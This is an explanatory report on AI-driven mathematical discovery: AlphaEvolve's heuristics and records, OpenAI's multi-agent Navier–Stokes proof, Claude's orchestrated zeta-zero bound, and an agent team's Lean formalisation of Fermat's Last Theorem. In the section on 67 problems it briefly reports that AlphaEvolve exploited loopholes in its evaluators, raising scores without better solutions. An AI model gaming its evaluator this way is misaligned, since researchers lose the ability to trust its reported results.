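Google's data centres have to decide which machine runs each job. A machine can run out of memory while it still has processors free, and those processors then sit idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that scores each available machine. Let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule is

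score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the machine with the highest score is preferred. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 2 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 4 gigabytes free gets −3. A machine with 4 processors and 20 gigabytes free gets −5.8, because the job would use up half its processors and leave most of its memory without enough processors to go with it.

The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. The team then tested the rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, and deployed it across Google's machines, where it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Novikov and colleagues preferred this method to training a neural network, partly because engineers can read and debug a one-line rule.

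AlphaEvolve also made a piece of matrix multiplication code used in training Gemini run 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This kind of work had taken Google's engineers months, and AlphaEvolve did it in days. These gains are small percentages of very large costs. The 0.7% was measured after deployment, which makes it stronger evidence than a simulated score would be.

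### Which records still stand

| Record | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 512-point cap set in dimension 8 (FunSearch, 2023) | Still the largest known |
| Growth rate of cap sets at least 2.2202 (FunSearch, 2023) | Beaten: at least 2.2292 |
| 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices (AlphaEvolve, 2025) | No lower count found; complex numbers no longer needed |
| 593 balls in 11 dimensions (AlphaEvolve, 2025) | Beaten: 604 |

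*Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (Holden, November 2026) still listed 512 as the best result for dimension 8. Holden also used FunSearch's set to build a new record set of 1,104 points in dimension 9, which consists of two layers equivalent to the FunSearch set and a layer of 80 points between them.

*X-evolve* later raised the lower bound on the growth rate to 2.2203 with a similar search. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proved a bound of 2.2292 with a new theoretical construction. Lu's improvement over FunSearch's bound is about four times as large as FunSearch's improvement over the previous one.

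Researchers have improved the method for 4×4 matrices without lowering the number of multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers within weeks. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, such as additions. The 2026 paper does not claim that 48 is the minimum or that the method runs faster on real computers.

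AlphaEvolve's record of 593 touching balls lasted less than a year. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, report that agents on a shared online platform raised it to 594 and then to 604. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, still gave 604 as the latest figure in September. Mikhail Ganzhinov, the mathematician who found the arrangement of 592, had called the bound in dimension 11 "still quite weak" and predicted a figure well beyond 600 in *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT. AlphaEvolve had improved a weak record by one ball when at least 11 more were possible.

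Other AlphaEvolve records have also been beaten. Bianchi and colleagues list 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve held the best score among those they compared. By May 2026, agents on the platform had beaten nine of these scores, in some cases by a difference that appears only from the seventh decimal place. A good evaluator can confirm that a solution is better than the last one, but it doesn't measure how much improvement is still possible.

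### Successes and failures on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems and reported both failures and successes. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. The researchers consider this ability to cover many problems quickly one of the system's main strengths, since specialists using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the individual results.

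Some results went beyond a single size of problem. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. Georgiev and colleagues scored each program on many prime numbers p at once, which favoured general rules over solutions for one case. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a rule for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It gives a set of at most

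p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the space. The two main terms match the best earlier result, so the improvement is in the smaller remainder. Google DeepMind's reasoning system Deep Think proved formulas for the sizes of such sets, and in one case another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and the researchers checked it by hand.

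The search fell short on a related problem about Nikodym sets. In one version, the aim is to leave out as many of the q² points in a plane as possible. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q points. Mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2), which is far more when q is large. When the researchers told AlphaEvolve that this was possible, but not how to do it, it found several constructions that achieved it. In higher dimensions, it produced a promising but complicated construction, which the researchers simplified by hand into a better one.

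Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements produce small increases in the score. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. When two cylinders move from three centimetres apart to one, a score based on distances rises, while a count of touching pairs stays the same. The search was faster and got further with the distance-based score. The researchers also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in evaluators, so a higher score did not always mean a better solution.

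AlphaEvolve can prove that a set of a certain size exists by finding one, but whatever score it uses, it can't show by searching that no better set exists. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it is good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, where the obstacle was the time needed to find the right combination of standard ideas. They do not recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight.

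### Cheap models, strong models and variety

Georgiev and colleagues also compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, which would still make the bill for the model roughly 7 to 15 times lower. The cheapest way to beat the published record was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars. But every call produces a program to evaluate, so the cost of evaluation doubles, and when evaluation is expensive the stronger model may cost less overall. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

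Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that also included a cheap one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model added variety, even though its ideas were worse on average. That fits the selection view, since an evaluator can easily discard bad ideas but needs some model to propose a good one.

### Wider use in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a company announcement from May, reports uses well outside mathematics. AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, and errors in detecting genetic variants fell by 30%. For electricity grids, it raised a neural network's rate of finding workable plans from 14% to over 88%. Google now regularly uses it to help design its chips. Google is making it available to businesses through Google Cloud, and the delivery company FM Logistic used it to find routes 10.4% more efficient than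 its previous ones. Google DeepMind selected these successes itself, so they show the range of uses but not how often the system fails.

Mathematicians have continued to use AlphaEvolve for harder evaluations. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. Each program took about five hours to evaluate on a single graphics processor, which would have been far too slow for FunSearch. The researchers then confirmed the improved bound with exact arithmetic, because rounding errors could have made it look better than it was.

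FunSearch, the older and simpler system, is still in use. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) describes experiments with a public version of it that cost about $10 in total. The researchers occasionally tried larger models and noticed no improvement, and in their earlier work with FunSearch they had found no consistent benefit from more expensive models. FunSearch prompts the model for one short function and provides little background, so a stronger model may have little opportunity to use its extra ability.

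Researchers without access to AlphaEvolve can use OpenEvolve, an open-source program based on it. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used it to fill grids with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns meeting only in ones. They began with mostly cheap models, which could design a basic program but could not get close to the theoretical maximum, so they used a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, for most of the later calls. Each grid size cost less than $30. For three sizes, the search reached a known upper limit, which settled the exact answer for the first time. It also produced bounds for 41 other open cases, which had no earlier published bounds. The fairest test is the seven sizes for which mathematicians already knew the answer, and the search reached the maximum in four of them.

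## Teams that explore separately and share what they find

A partial proof is hard to score automatically, even with Lean, so a team of agents looking for a proof needs another way to decide which attempts deserve more work and what to pass on from failed ones. On the teamwork view, the result depends on these decisions as well as on the number of tokens used. OpenAI's proof about moving fluids and Anthropic's proof about the zeros of the zeta function, both from 2026, come with detailed accounts of how the agents worked.

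### What OpenAI's agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they can be written as

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure (divided by the density), and f any outside force. The number ν is the viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow more slowly than water. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed.

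For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can form a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a flow that forms a singularity. A smooth force acts on fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's energy stays finite throughout. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches long and thin as its speed grows without limit.

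The hard part is keeping the force smooth. Anyone can write down a flow that becomes infinitely fast and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force normally becomes infinite too. In the agents' flow, the huge terms in the equation cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force f. Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had laid the groundwork by combining infinitely many well-behaved layers of flow into one with a singularity, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth.

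Proving any one of four versions of the official problem settles the prize problem. In versions A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats at regular intervals. In versions C and D, a smooth force can cause a breakdown in those two settings. The agents proved C and D, which leaves open what happens without a force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result in November.

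### How the run unfolded

OpenAI set a new internal model, still in training, to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important questions. It started on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups of different sizes, and agents could message others in their group.

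OpenAI gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, it suggested A and B to some groups and C and D to others. If the agents had chosen for themselves, many might have picked the same side, because copies of one model tend to share its leanings. The literature they learned from also favored one side. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed in a Navier–Stokes singularity. Assigning the versions ensured that some agents would look for one. It also meant that other groups spent their effort on A and B, which did not produce a proof.

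OpenAI also gave the agents some problems it considered easier. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with the viscosity set to zero. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and proved that a fluid with no viscosity and no outside force can develop a singularity. The result surprised OpenAI's researchers, who now judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising of the large problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and added the Euler result to the agents' prompts. When a further trained version of the model became available during the effort, they switched the agents to it.

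The groups still worked on different approaches. After a while, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to combine the most useful insights from each group, and wrote follow-up prompts based on them. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and received such prompts. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents were launched. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to formalise the proof and check it in Lean.

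Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI heard of his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released.

### Tokens per agent and per message

OpenAI published totals for the run. Across all the problems, the agents sent 4.9 million messages and wrote about 300 billion tokens. Navier–Stokes accounted for 2.7 million of the messages and about 130 billion of the tokens. Dividing by 10,000 agents gives rough averages:

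- 130 billion tokens / 10,000 agents = 13 million tokens per agent
- 2.7 million messages / 10,000 agents = 270 messages per agent
- 130 billion tokens / 2.7 million messages = about 48,000 tokens per message

The figure of 48,000 tokens per message is the agents' total output, including reasoning and code, divided by the number of messages they sent. At three-quarters of a word per token, the agents wrote the equivalent of 36,000 words for each message sent.

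These averages may not be close to the figures for any actual agent. The 10,000 agents belonged to the successful group, but other groups also worked on Navier–Stokes, and their tokens and messages are presumably in the totals. Agents joined at different times, and some probably wrote far more than others. The totals also count only output. If one agent sends a message to a thousand others, the 130 billion does not include their reading of it.

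The agents probably did not all work for 88 hours either. The Euler group needed about 50 hours, so the agents that OpenAI moved afterwards had at most about 38 left. If 10,000 agents worked for those 38 hours, they put in 380,000 hours, which would take one agent 43 years. The Euler proof took about 5,000 agent-hours, or seven months for one agent. The team made a very long search fit into a week, whatever else it contributed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

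Much smaller efforts have since produced new mathematics. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results on open problems. The company said that most came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates 1 to 20 million tokens per result. The average Navier–Stokes agent used about as many tokens as it took to produce one of these entire proofs, so the model's own ability must explain part of the September success.

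### What the Euler proof contributed

The Euler proof might have helped because its ideas carried over to Navier–Stokes, or because OpenAI learned from its existence where to send its agents. Bubeck's description favours the second explanation. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, whereas OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. If that report is right, the agents may have taken fairly little of the Navier–Stokes argument from the Euler proof.

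Knowing where to send agents can be valuable by itself. Suppose that 12,000 agents work on six problems, 2,000 on each. The agents can solve only one of the problems, and its proof needs 400,000 agent-hours of work, which can be divided perfectly among any number of agents. If every agent stays on its original problem, the proof takes 200 hours. If an early result identifies the solvable problem after 50 hours and all the agents move to it, they finish the remaining 300,000 agent-hours in 25 hours, for a total of 75.

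| | Agents stay | Agents move after 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the proof | 200 hours | 75 hours |
| Agent-hours spent on all problems | 2.4 million | 900,000 |

In an example with invented numbers, the budget is one million agent-hours, and only the team that moves its agents between problems gets the proof. This illustrates how organisation could matter when the token budget is fixed. But a misleading early result would draw agents away from the one problem they could solve.

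In this setting, solving an easier problem partly substitutes for an evaluator. Nobody could score a half-finished Navier–Stokes proof, but a complete proof about the Euler equations was a sign of progress that people could act on.

The account shows that the successful group used other groups' findings, but not that it needed them. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a group of the same size that worked without the Euler result or the consolidated insights, and the improved model also arrived during the effort.

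### Zeros of the zeta function

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a result from a much smaller team. The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as input, and the inputs that make it zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood family, lie on one vertical line, called the critical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them lie on it. An unreleased version of Claude raised this proven minimum to 67.2%.

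Claude's *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* also proves that these zeros are simple, meaning that none of them coincide. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, which puts the share on the line at 100% but doesn't imply that the zeros are simple.

The August result took two sessions and 31 million output tokens in all, about as many as two or three average agents used on Navier–Stokes. A member of Anthropic's staff who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. In the first session, Claude tried about 650 ideas without success. In the second, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (the workers in the orchestrator design) and found the new bound.

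### A thousand agents, then sixty

Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* reports that the first session, which failed, used around a thousand short-lived agents. The later attempt succeeded with 60. The first session had 650 ideas to explore, so each idea was examined by only one or two agents on average.

The first session left a file of 106 ideas that had survived an initial test. When the second session began, the orchestrator read the file and concluded that the ideas were all restatements of known theorems, statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, finite numerical checks, or near-tautologies, and that none was a partial proof. It passed the file to its subagents as a list of ideas not to repeat.

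Each new subagent worked from a written brief that set a target, listed the earlier reports to read first, and usually included the orchestrator's prediction of the outcome. The brief also required a control case, such as a function that resembles the zeta function but for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to fail. An argument that would also prove the hypothesis for that function must contain a mistake. Each subagent could see only its brief and the files named in it, not the other subagents or the conversation between the orchestrator and the human.

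Most attempts still failed. Anthropic's account sorts the 60 subagents by what they turned out to be for:

| Purpose | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Attempts on the Riemann hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Refereeing and other checks | 13 |
| Other products of the session | 7 |
| Work useful to the paper but outside the proof | 6 |
| Core ideas of the proof | 2 |
| Literature review and writing | 2 |

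Two of the 30 never ran, because the human interrupted them just after launch. More than a fifth of the subagents only checked other agents' work.

### How a failed attempt suggested the next one

One of the agents that failed, labelled R4, tried to construct a mathematical object whose existence would imply the Riemann hypothesis. The construction could work only if a certain quantity, calculated from the primes, never became negative. R4 found that it was negative on roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the part of the critical line it examined.

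The orchestrator reported the failure and did nothing with it for twelve hours. Then the human asked for more ideas, and it drew up seven new directions based on what its agents had found that day. One of them tried to use R4's negative values. The orchestrator reasoned that if it could limit how many negative directions a related expression has, it could limit how many zeros lie off the critical line. It launched agents on four of the seven, and one of the four, labelled E2, found the first half of the result.

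The expression, called the Weil form, can be calculated from either the zeros or the primes, so facts about primes give information about zeros that nobody has located. In a finite version, each zero on the line contributes at most one positive direction. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair contributes at most one positive and one negative direction.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), an annotated transcript of E2's work, shows the agent rejecting its brief. Within 50 minutes, E2 had argued that the number of negative directions is zero in every range it could compute, so counting them would lead nowhere. About an hour and a half later, it wrote down an argument that counts the positive directions instead. The primes show that there are at least three-quarters as many positive directions as zeros. If a share x of the zeros is on the line, the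 rest form (1 − x)/2 pairs for each zero in the total, so

x + (1 − x)/2 ≥ 3/4, and therefore x ≥ 1/2.

At least half of the zeros are on the line, which already beat the old record of 41.6%.

R4's failure led to the question that E2 received, but E2 found that R4's quantity was not the right one and used none of R4's calculations in the proof. The orchestrator had predicted three possible outcomes, all wrong. Sharing helped by suggesting where to look. Sixty instances given the original request and working without contact could not have followed the same path, because E2's brief depended on a result that did not exist when the session started.

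### From one half to two thirds

The human then asked for the bound to be raised to two thirds. The orchestrator noticed that replacing 3/4 with 5/6 in the inequality would give exactly that. It saw two ways to improve the argument and assigned an agent to each. One agent tried to increase the 3/4 by choosing better test functions, and raised the bound from 50% to 50.66%. The other, labelled E2-pairs, looked for a way to make pairs off the line count for less.

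The agent E2-pairs spent an hour on numerical experiments that contradicted a premise of its brief. It then wrote down a new inequality with a five-line proof. Four minutes later a technical error stopped it, but it had saved the proof to a file, so the orchestrator could read it and check each line. The orchestrator restarted the agent, which derived the two-thirds bound in eleven more minutes. Combining the new inequality with the better test functions, which had achieved little by themselves, raised the bound to the final 67.2%.

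### Referees that could not see each other

The orchestrator doubted E2's claim. "My prior is that it's wrong," it told the human, and within ten minutes it launched three referees with instructions to find the mistake. Each examined a different part of the argument, and none could read the others' reports. One tried to build a counterexample by placing hundreds of artificial zeros off the line, but the method never certified any of them as being on it.

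Two of the referees independently found the same gap. One of them proposed a repair, and a fourth referee made it rigorous. Another agent, which was not allowed to read E2's proof, derived the part about primes from scratch. A referee took under two minutes to produce an independent proof of the new inequality in the two-thirds argument, and the paper uses that proof.

Agreement between referees is more informative when they work separately, since a referee that has read another's verdict may just repeat it. But all the referees were copies of Claude, so they could still miss the same errors. One was at least 99% confident in the new inequality, but only about 40% confident in the whole two-thirds result. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians later studied and validated the argument, and Claude produced a Lean formalisation with another staff member.

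### What changed between the sessions

According to Anthropic, both sessions used an unreleased research version of Claude, so a better model is not the obvious explanation for the difference. The second session used far fewer agents but gave each one more time and a more specific task. Its agents built on one another's reports and tested their arguments on cases designed to expose errors. The goal also shifted. Proving that half the zeros are on the line does not prove the Riemann hypothesis, so agents pursuing only the hypothesis might have discarded such a proof.

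Several of these changes happened together, and Anthropic hasn't tested them separately. The first session already included agents that criticised ideas, so criticism alone was evidently not enough. The human also sent frequent encouragement. The 31 million token total isn't broken down by session, and if the second session used most of the tokens, some of its success may be due to that.

The account of the session also has limits. Claude compiled it from the logs, and no human wrote or edited any of it. According to the account, nothing in the two arguments came from the first session's output, but some entries in the old file described similar ideas and may have prompted the orchestrator's new direction. The logs don't contain the model's private reasoning, so they can't show whether those entries did.

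### Separate first, then share

The two runs differed enormously in size and in how their agents communicated.

| | Navier–Stokes | Zeros of the zeta function |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 10,000 at once in the successful group | About 60 over the second session |
| Output tokens | About 130 billion | 31 million over both sessions |
| Contact between agents | Messages within each group | None; reports went to the orchestrator |
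| How findings spread | Codex consolidated insights for new prompts | The orchestrator named earlier reports in new briefs |

Even so, both began by giving their agents different starting points. OpenAI gave its groups different versions of the problem, and the Claude orchestrator started thirteen approaches in its first half hour, some based on well-known research programmes and others meant to invent new methods. Starting more agents would not guarantee this variety, since copies with the same prompt may all take the model's default approach.

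Both also kept lines of work separate before combining their findings. FunSearch's islands serve a similar purpose. If agents see each other's early work, a plausible wrong idea can spread through the team before anyone has tested it. But agents that wait to share may repeat work or miss a warning. The orchestrator's list of failed ideas reduced these problems without steering agents toward a particular route.

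An early success then changed what the agents worked on. OpenAI's researchers moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler proof. After E2's result, the human asked for two thirds, and the orchestrator assigned new agents "to compound what's working rather than scatter". Both moves were based on a finished theorem, which was safer than relying on a promising but unfinished argument. The prediction in E2's brief, for example, turned out to be wrong.

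The amount of communication mattered less than might be expected, at least for the smaller problem. The Navier–Stokes agents sent an average of 270 messages each, while E2 read three earlier agents' reports before starting, worked alone for three and a half hours, and sent back one report.

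## Teams that split a job into pieces that can be checked

The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes and on the zeta function did not know in advance which approach would succeed. In other jobs, people already know which approach to take, and the difficulty is the amount of work. A second form of the teamwork view is that many agents help with such a job if it divides into parts with clear interfaces, so that an agent can work on one part knowing only what the other parts will provide. Each part also needs a check to keep its mistakes from spreading to the others.

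The largest example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of Claude agents wrote in Lean in August 2026.

### A 129-page proof becomes 13 million lines

Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents had a proof to translate, but a Lean translation must include every step that human readers fill in for themselves and any earlier results that nobody has formalised yet. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community project to formalise the proof in Lean, which is funded until 2029. In its current phase, the project aims only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

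Anthropic reports that the Claude agents took 11 days to prove the theorem from the axioms. The finished proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, or roughly 440 lines per theorem. The agents produced about six billion output tokens, which is roughly 200,000 per theorem and about a twentieth of what OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes.

With so many pieces, each one needs to be checked, even if the agents are very reliable. If each theorem had a 99.99% chance of being correct and errors were independent, the chance that all 29,500 were correct would be 0.9999^29,500, or about 5%.

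### Why the first attempts failed

Anthropic's earlier attempts also used several agents. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University group whose members built the platform for the successful run, adds that agents duplicated one another's work. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

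*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a large team has trouble working on one set of Lean files because the agents' edits interfere with each other. When one file changes, Lean has to recompile everything that depends on it, even if the change is only inside a proof. Earlier teams handled this by merging changes one at a time, but the queue became their bottleneck, and more agents would make such a queue longer.

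### How an agent proves or splits a statement

Prove2Me, the platform that Chen and colleagues describe, stores each theorem on its own "card", which holds a plain-language description, the definitions the theorem needs, and the formal statement. Proofs go in separate files, and nobody can edit a statement after it is published.

An agent that takes an open card can do one of three things:

- Prove the statement, by submitting a Lean file that proves exactly what is on the card.
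- Disprove it, by submitting a proof of its negation.
- Split it, by submitting a proof that relies on other statements, including ones that nobody has proved yet. Those become open cards for other agents.

The platform compiles each submission and accepts it if the statement matches the card and the proof contains no gaps or new axioms. A proof of the third kind, which Chen and colleagues call a "proof-sketch", treats the statements it relies on as assumptions. Once agents have proved all of them, the platform marks the original card as proved. Agents can look for open cards to work on and search the descriptions for results to reuse.

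Splitting also lets agents work on a long chain of results at the same time. Suppose ten lemmas each depend on the one before and each takes a day to prove. One agent proving them in order needs ten days. If all ten statements are available at the start, ten agents can finish in one day, because each can assume the previous lemma. The risk is that one of the statements is false. If nobody can prove the third lemma, the seven after it remain unproven because they depend on it.

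### A small tree

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, and an edge joins two corners when they differ in exactly one coordinate. Huang proved that any set of 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners, one more than half, includes a corner joined to at least √n others in the set. In four dimensions, for example, any nine of the 16 corners include one joined to at least two of the other eight.

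An agent split this theorem into three main lemmas about matrices and their eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches space:

1. A certain matrix that records the cube's edges has only two eigenvalues, √n and −√n, and each occurs 2ⁿ⁻¹ times.
2. Deleting some rows of a symmetric matrix, and the matching columns, can shift its eigenvalues only by a limited amount.
3. In a matrix of this kind, some corner has at least as many neighbours as the largest eigenvalue.

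Keeping 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners means deleting 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 rows. By the second lemma, that is one too few to remove every copy of √n, so the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least √n. The third lemma then gives a corner with enough neighbours.

Three agents could prove these lemmas without reading each other's work. The second lemma is a general fact about matrices, so agents on unrelated projects can use it too.

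A disproof also helped the project correct a theorem. One agent proposed a split that relied on a false statement, and another agent disproved that statement. The first agent then published a version with the missing boundary condition, and the corrected theorem completed that branch.

### Reviewing statements before proving them

Lean does not accept a proof of a false statement, so a false intermediate statement cannot make the final theorem wrong. But it can waste a lot of work, because some agents try to prove it while others build on it. In the Fermat run, other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, this caught several false statements early.

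Some reviews involved simple arithmetic. On the second day, an agent checked a card about the rational solutions of

y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15.

It substituted x = 5 and y = 9 and got 90 on both sides. It relied on a published classification for the claim that the card listed every solution.

Reviewers also made mistakes. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, a different objection led an agent to recheck a lemma it had approved, and it found that it had wrongly cancelled a multiplication from both sides of an equation. Cancelling fails in the same way on a 12-hour clock, where doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. A second reviewer was useful in both cases even though all the agents ran on the same model.

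### One branch of the Fermat tree

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. Such a solution would define an elliptic curve called the Frey curve, which has an equation like the one above. The proof shows that this curve would have properties that cannot all be true.

One branch of the tree is a case of a theorem by Barry Mazur. It concerns the points on the Frey curve that give zero when added to themselves p times, and it shows that this set of points has no smaller part that stands on its own. Mathematicians call this property irreducibility. For p = 11 and all primes from 17 upwards, the agents' argument rested on three cards:

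| Card | What it states, roughly |
|---|---|
| N1 | A certain group has only finitely many rational points |
| Second card | One particular point in that group is not zero |
| Third card | Reducing such points modulo a prime does not turn a nonzero point into zero |

If irreducibility failed, N1 and the third card would imply that the particular point is zero, which contradicts the second card. The smallest number of copies of that point that add up to zero is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms. For p = 17, the fraction is 4/3, so the number is 4. For p = 13, the fraction is 1, so the point is already zero and the argument fails. The smaller primes therefore needed separate arguments.

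On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan still estimated "1–3 weeks" for the rest of the branch. An agent working on the reduction step was stuck on a geometric approach but found an algebraic theorem that achieved the same result. By mid-afternoon, the estimate was down to between a few days and a week. At about 9:40 that evening, the platform accepted the last piece and the branch closed.

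Five hours later, after a remark from a human reviewer, an agent reread the finished branch to work out which of Mazur's arguments the team had used. The team had used one from 1977, not the 1978 argument that the agent believed people usually cite. Agents could evidently complete a branch without each of them knowing the whole argument.

The other branches closed at different times, and two of the deepest, including the central step of Wiles's argument, stayed open until the end. On the eleventh day, an agent proved the last open statement. Agents had already written all the proofs that depended on it, so the platform marked everything above it as proved within seconds, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

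### What people contributed

The only mathematics or Lean that people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose Columbia group built Prove2Me, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. Team members also offered encouragement.

However, the agents started with a lot of earlier human work. They followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified account of Wiles's proof, and used the plan from Buzzard's project for the opening step. They also built on Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and one other.

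The published proof names the large theorems that the argument needs, so the agents could also use it to divide the upper part of the tree. They still had to invent thousands of smaller statements, but they started with an outline, which the Navier–Stokes agents did not have.

### Putting the pieces together

Prove2Me checks each proof only against the statements it relies on, so a circular argument can pass. If card A assumes card B and card B assumes card A, both files can compile even though neither statement has been proved. Anthropic's team therefore rechecked the whole tree outside the platform. They recompiled every card from source, then built all of them as a single Lean project. The build would have failed if the theorem had depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second checking program, written independently in another language, also accepted the proof.

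Working on separate cards also led to duplication, which Claude described when Anthropic asked it to assess the result. About 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files appear word for word in another file. Roughly a fifth of all the lines are copies, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The agents could work independently partly because they wrote the same things again, which used some of the six billion tokens.

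The proof is also hard to maintain. An update to Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. The agents proved many of the famous intermediate theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's theorem requires. Buzzard's project is slower partly because it aims for general results that people can read and reuse. These limitations don't matter for the narrower goal of establishing that the theorem follows from the axioms.

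### Was it the platform, the model or the number of agents?

Using several agents was not enough by itself, since a group without the shared tree failed and a group with it succeeded. DAPLab concludes that the agents' environment matters as much as the model, though it also built the platform. Anthropic has not published a comparison in which only the platform changed.

Chen and colleagues compare smaller Prove2Me projects with an earlier effort that a single organisation ran on its own computers. The two projects below are similar in size.

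| | Centrally run team | Prove2Me |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Combinatorics textbook | Textbook on bandit algorithms |
| Lines of Lean | 130,000 | 151,000 |
| Agents | 30,000 | 6 |
| Time | 7 days | 13 days |
| Cost | About $100,000 | About $400 |

The large difference in cost is hard to interpret because the first figure is an estimate at metered prices and the second is the price of two flat-rate subscriptions. The books also differ, and the Prove2Me agents used newer models. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the models. The table does show that formalising a textbook no longer requires thousands of agents.

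A single agent could also use a tree like this. It could prove one card, forget the details, and later check the tree for what was still open. The tree may therefore have solved the problem of keeping track of open work, while the number of agents mainly saved time. If 50 agents worked throughout the 11 days, one agent would need 550 days to do the same work. Nobody has tried this, so whether one agent would finish is uncertain.

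### Dividing the work by role

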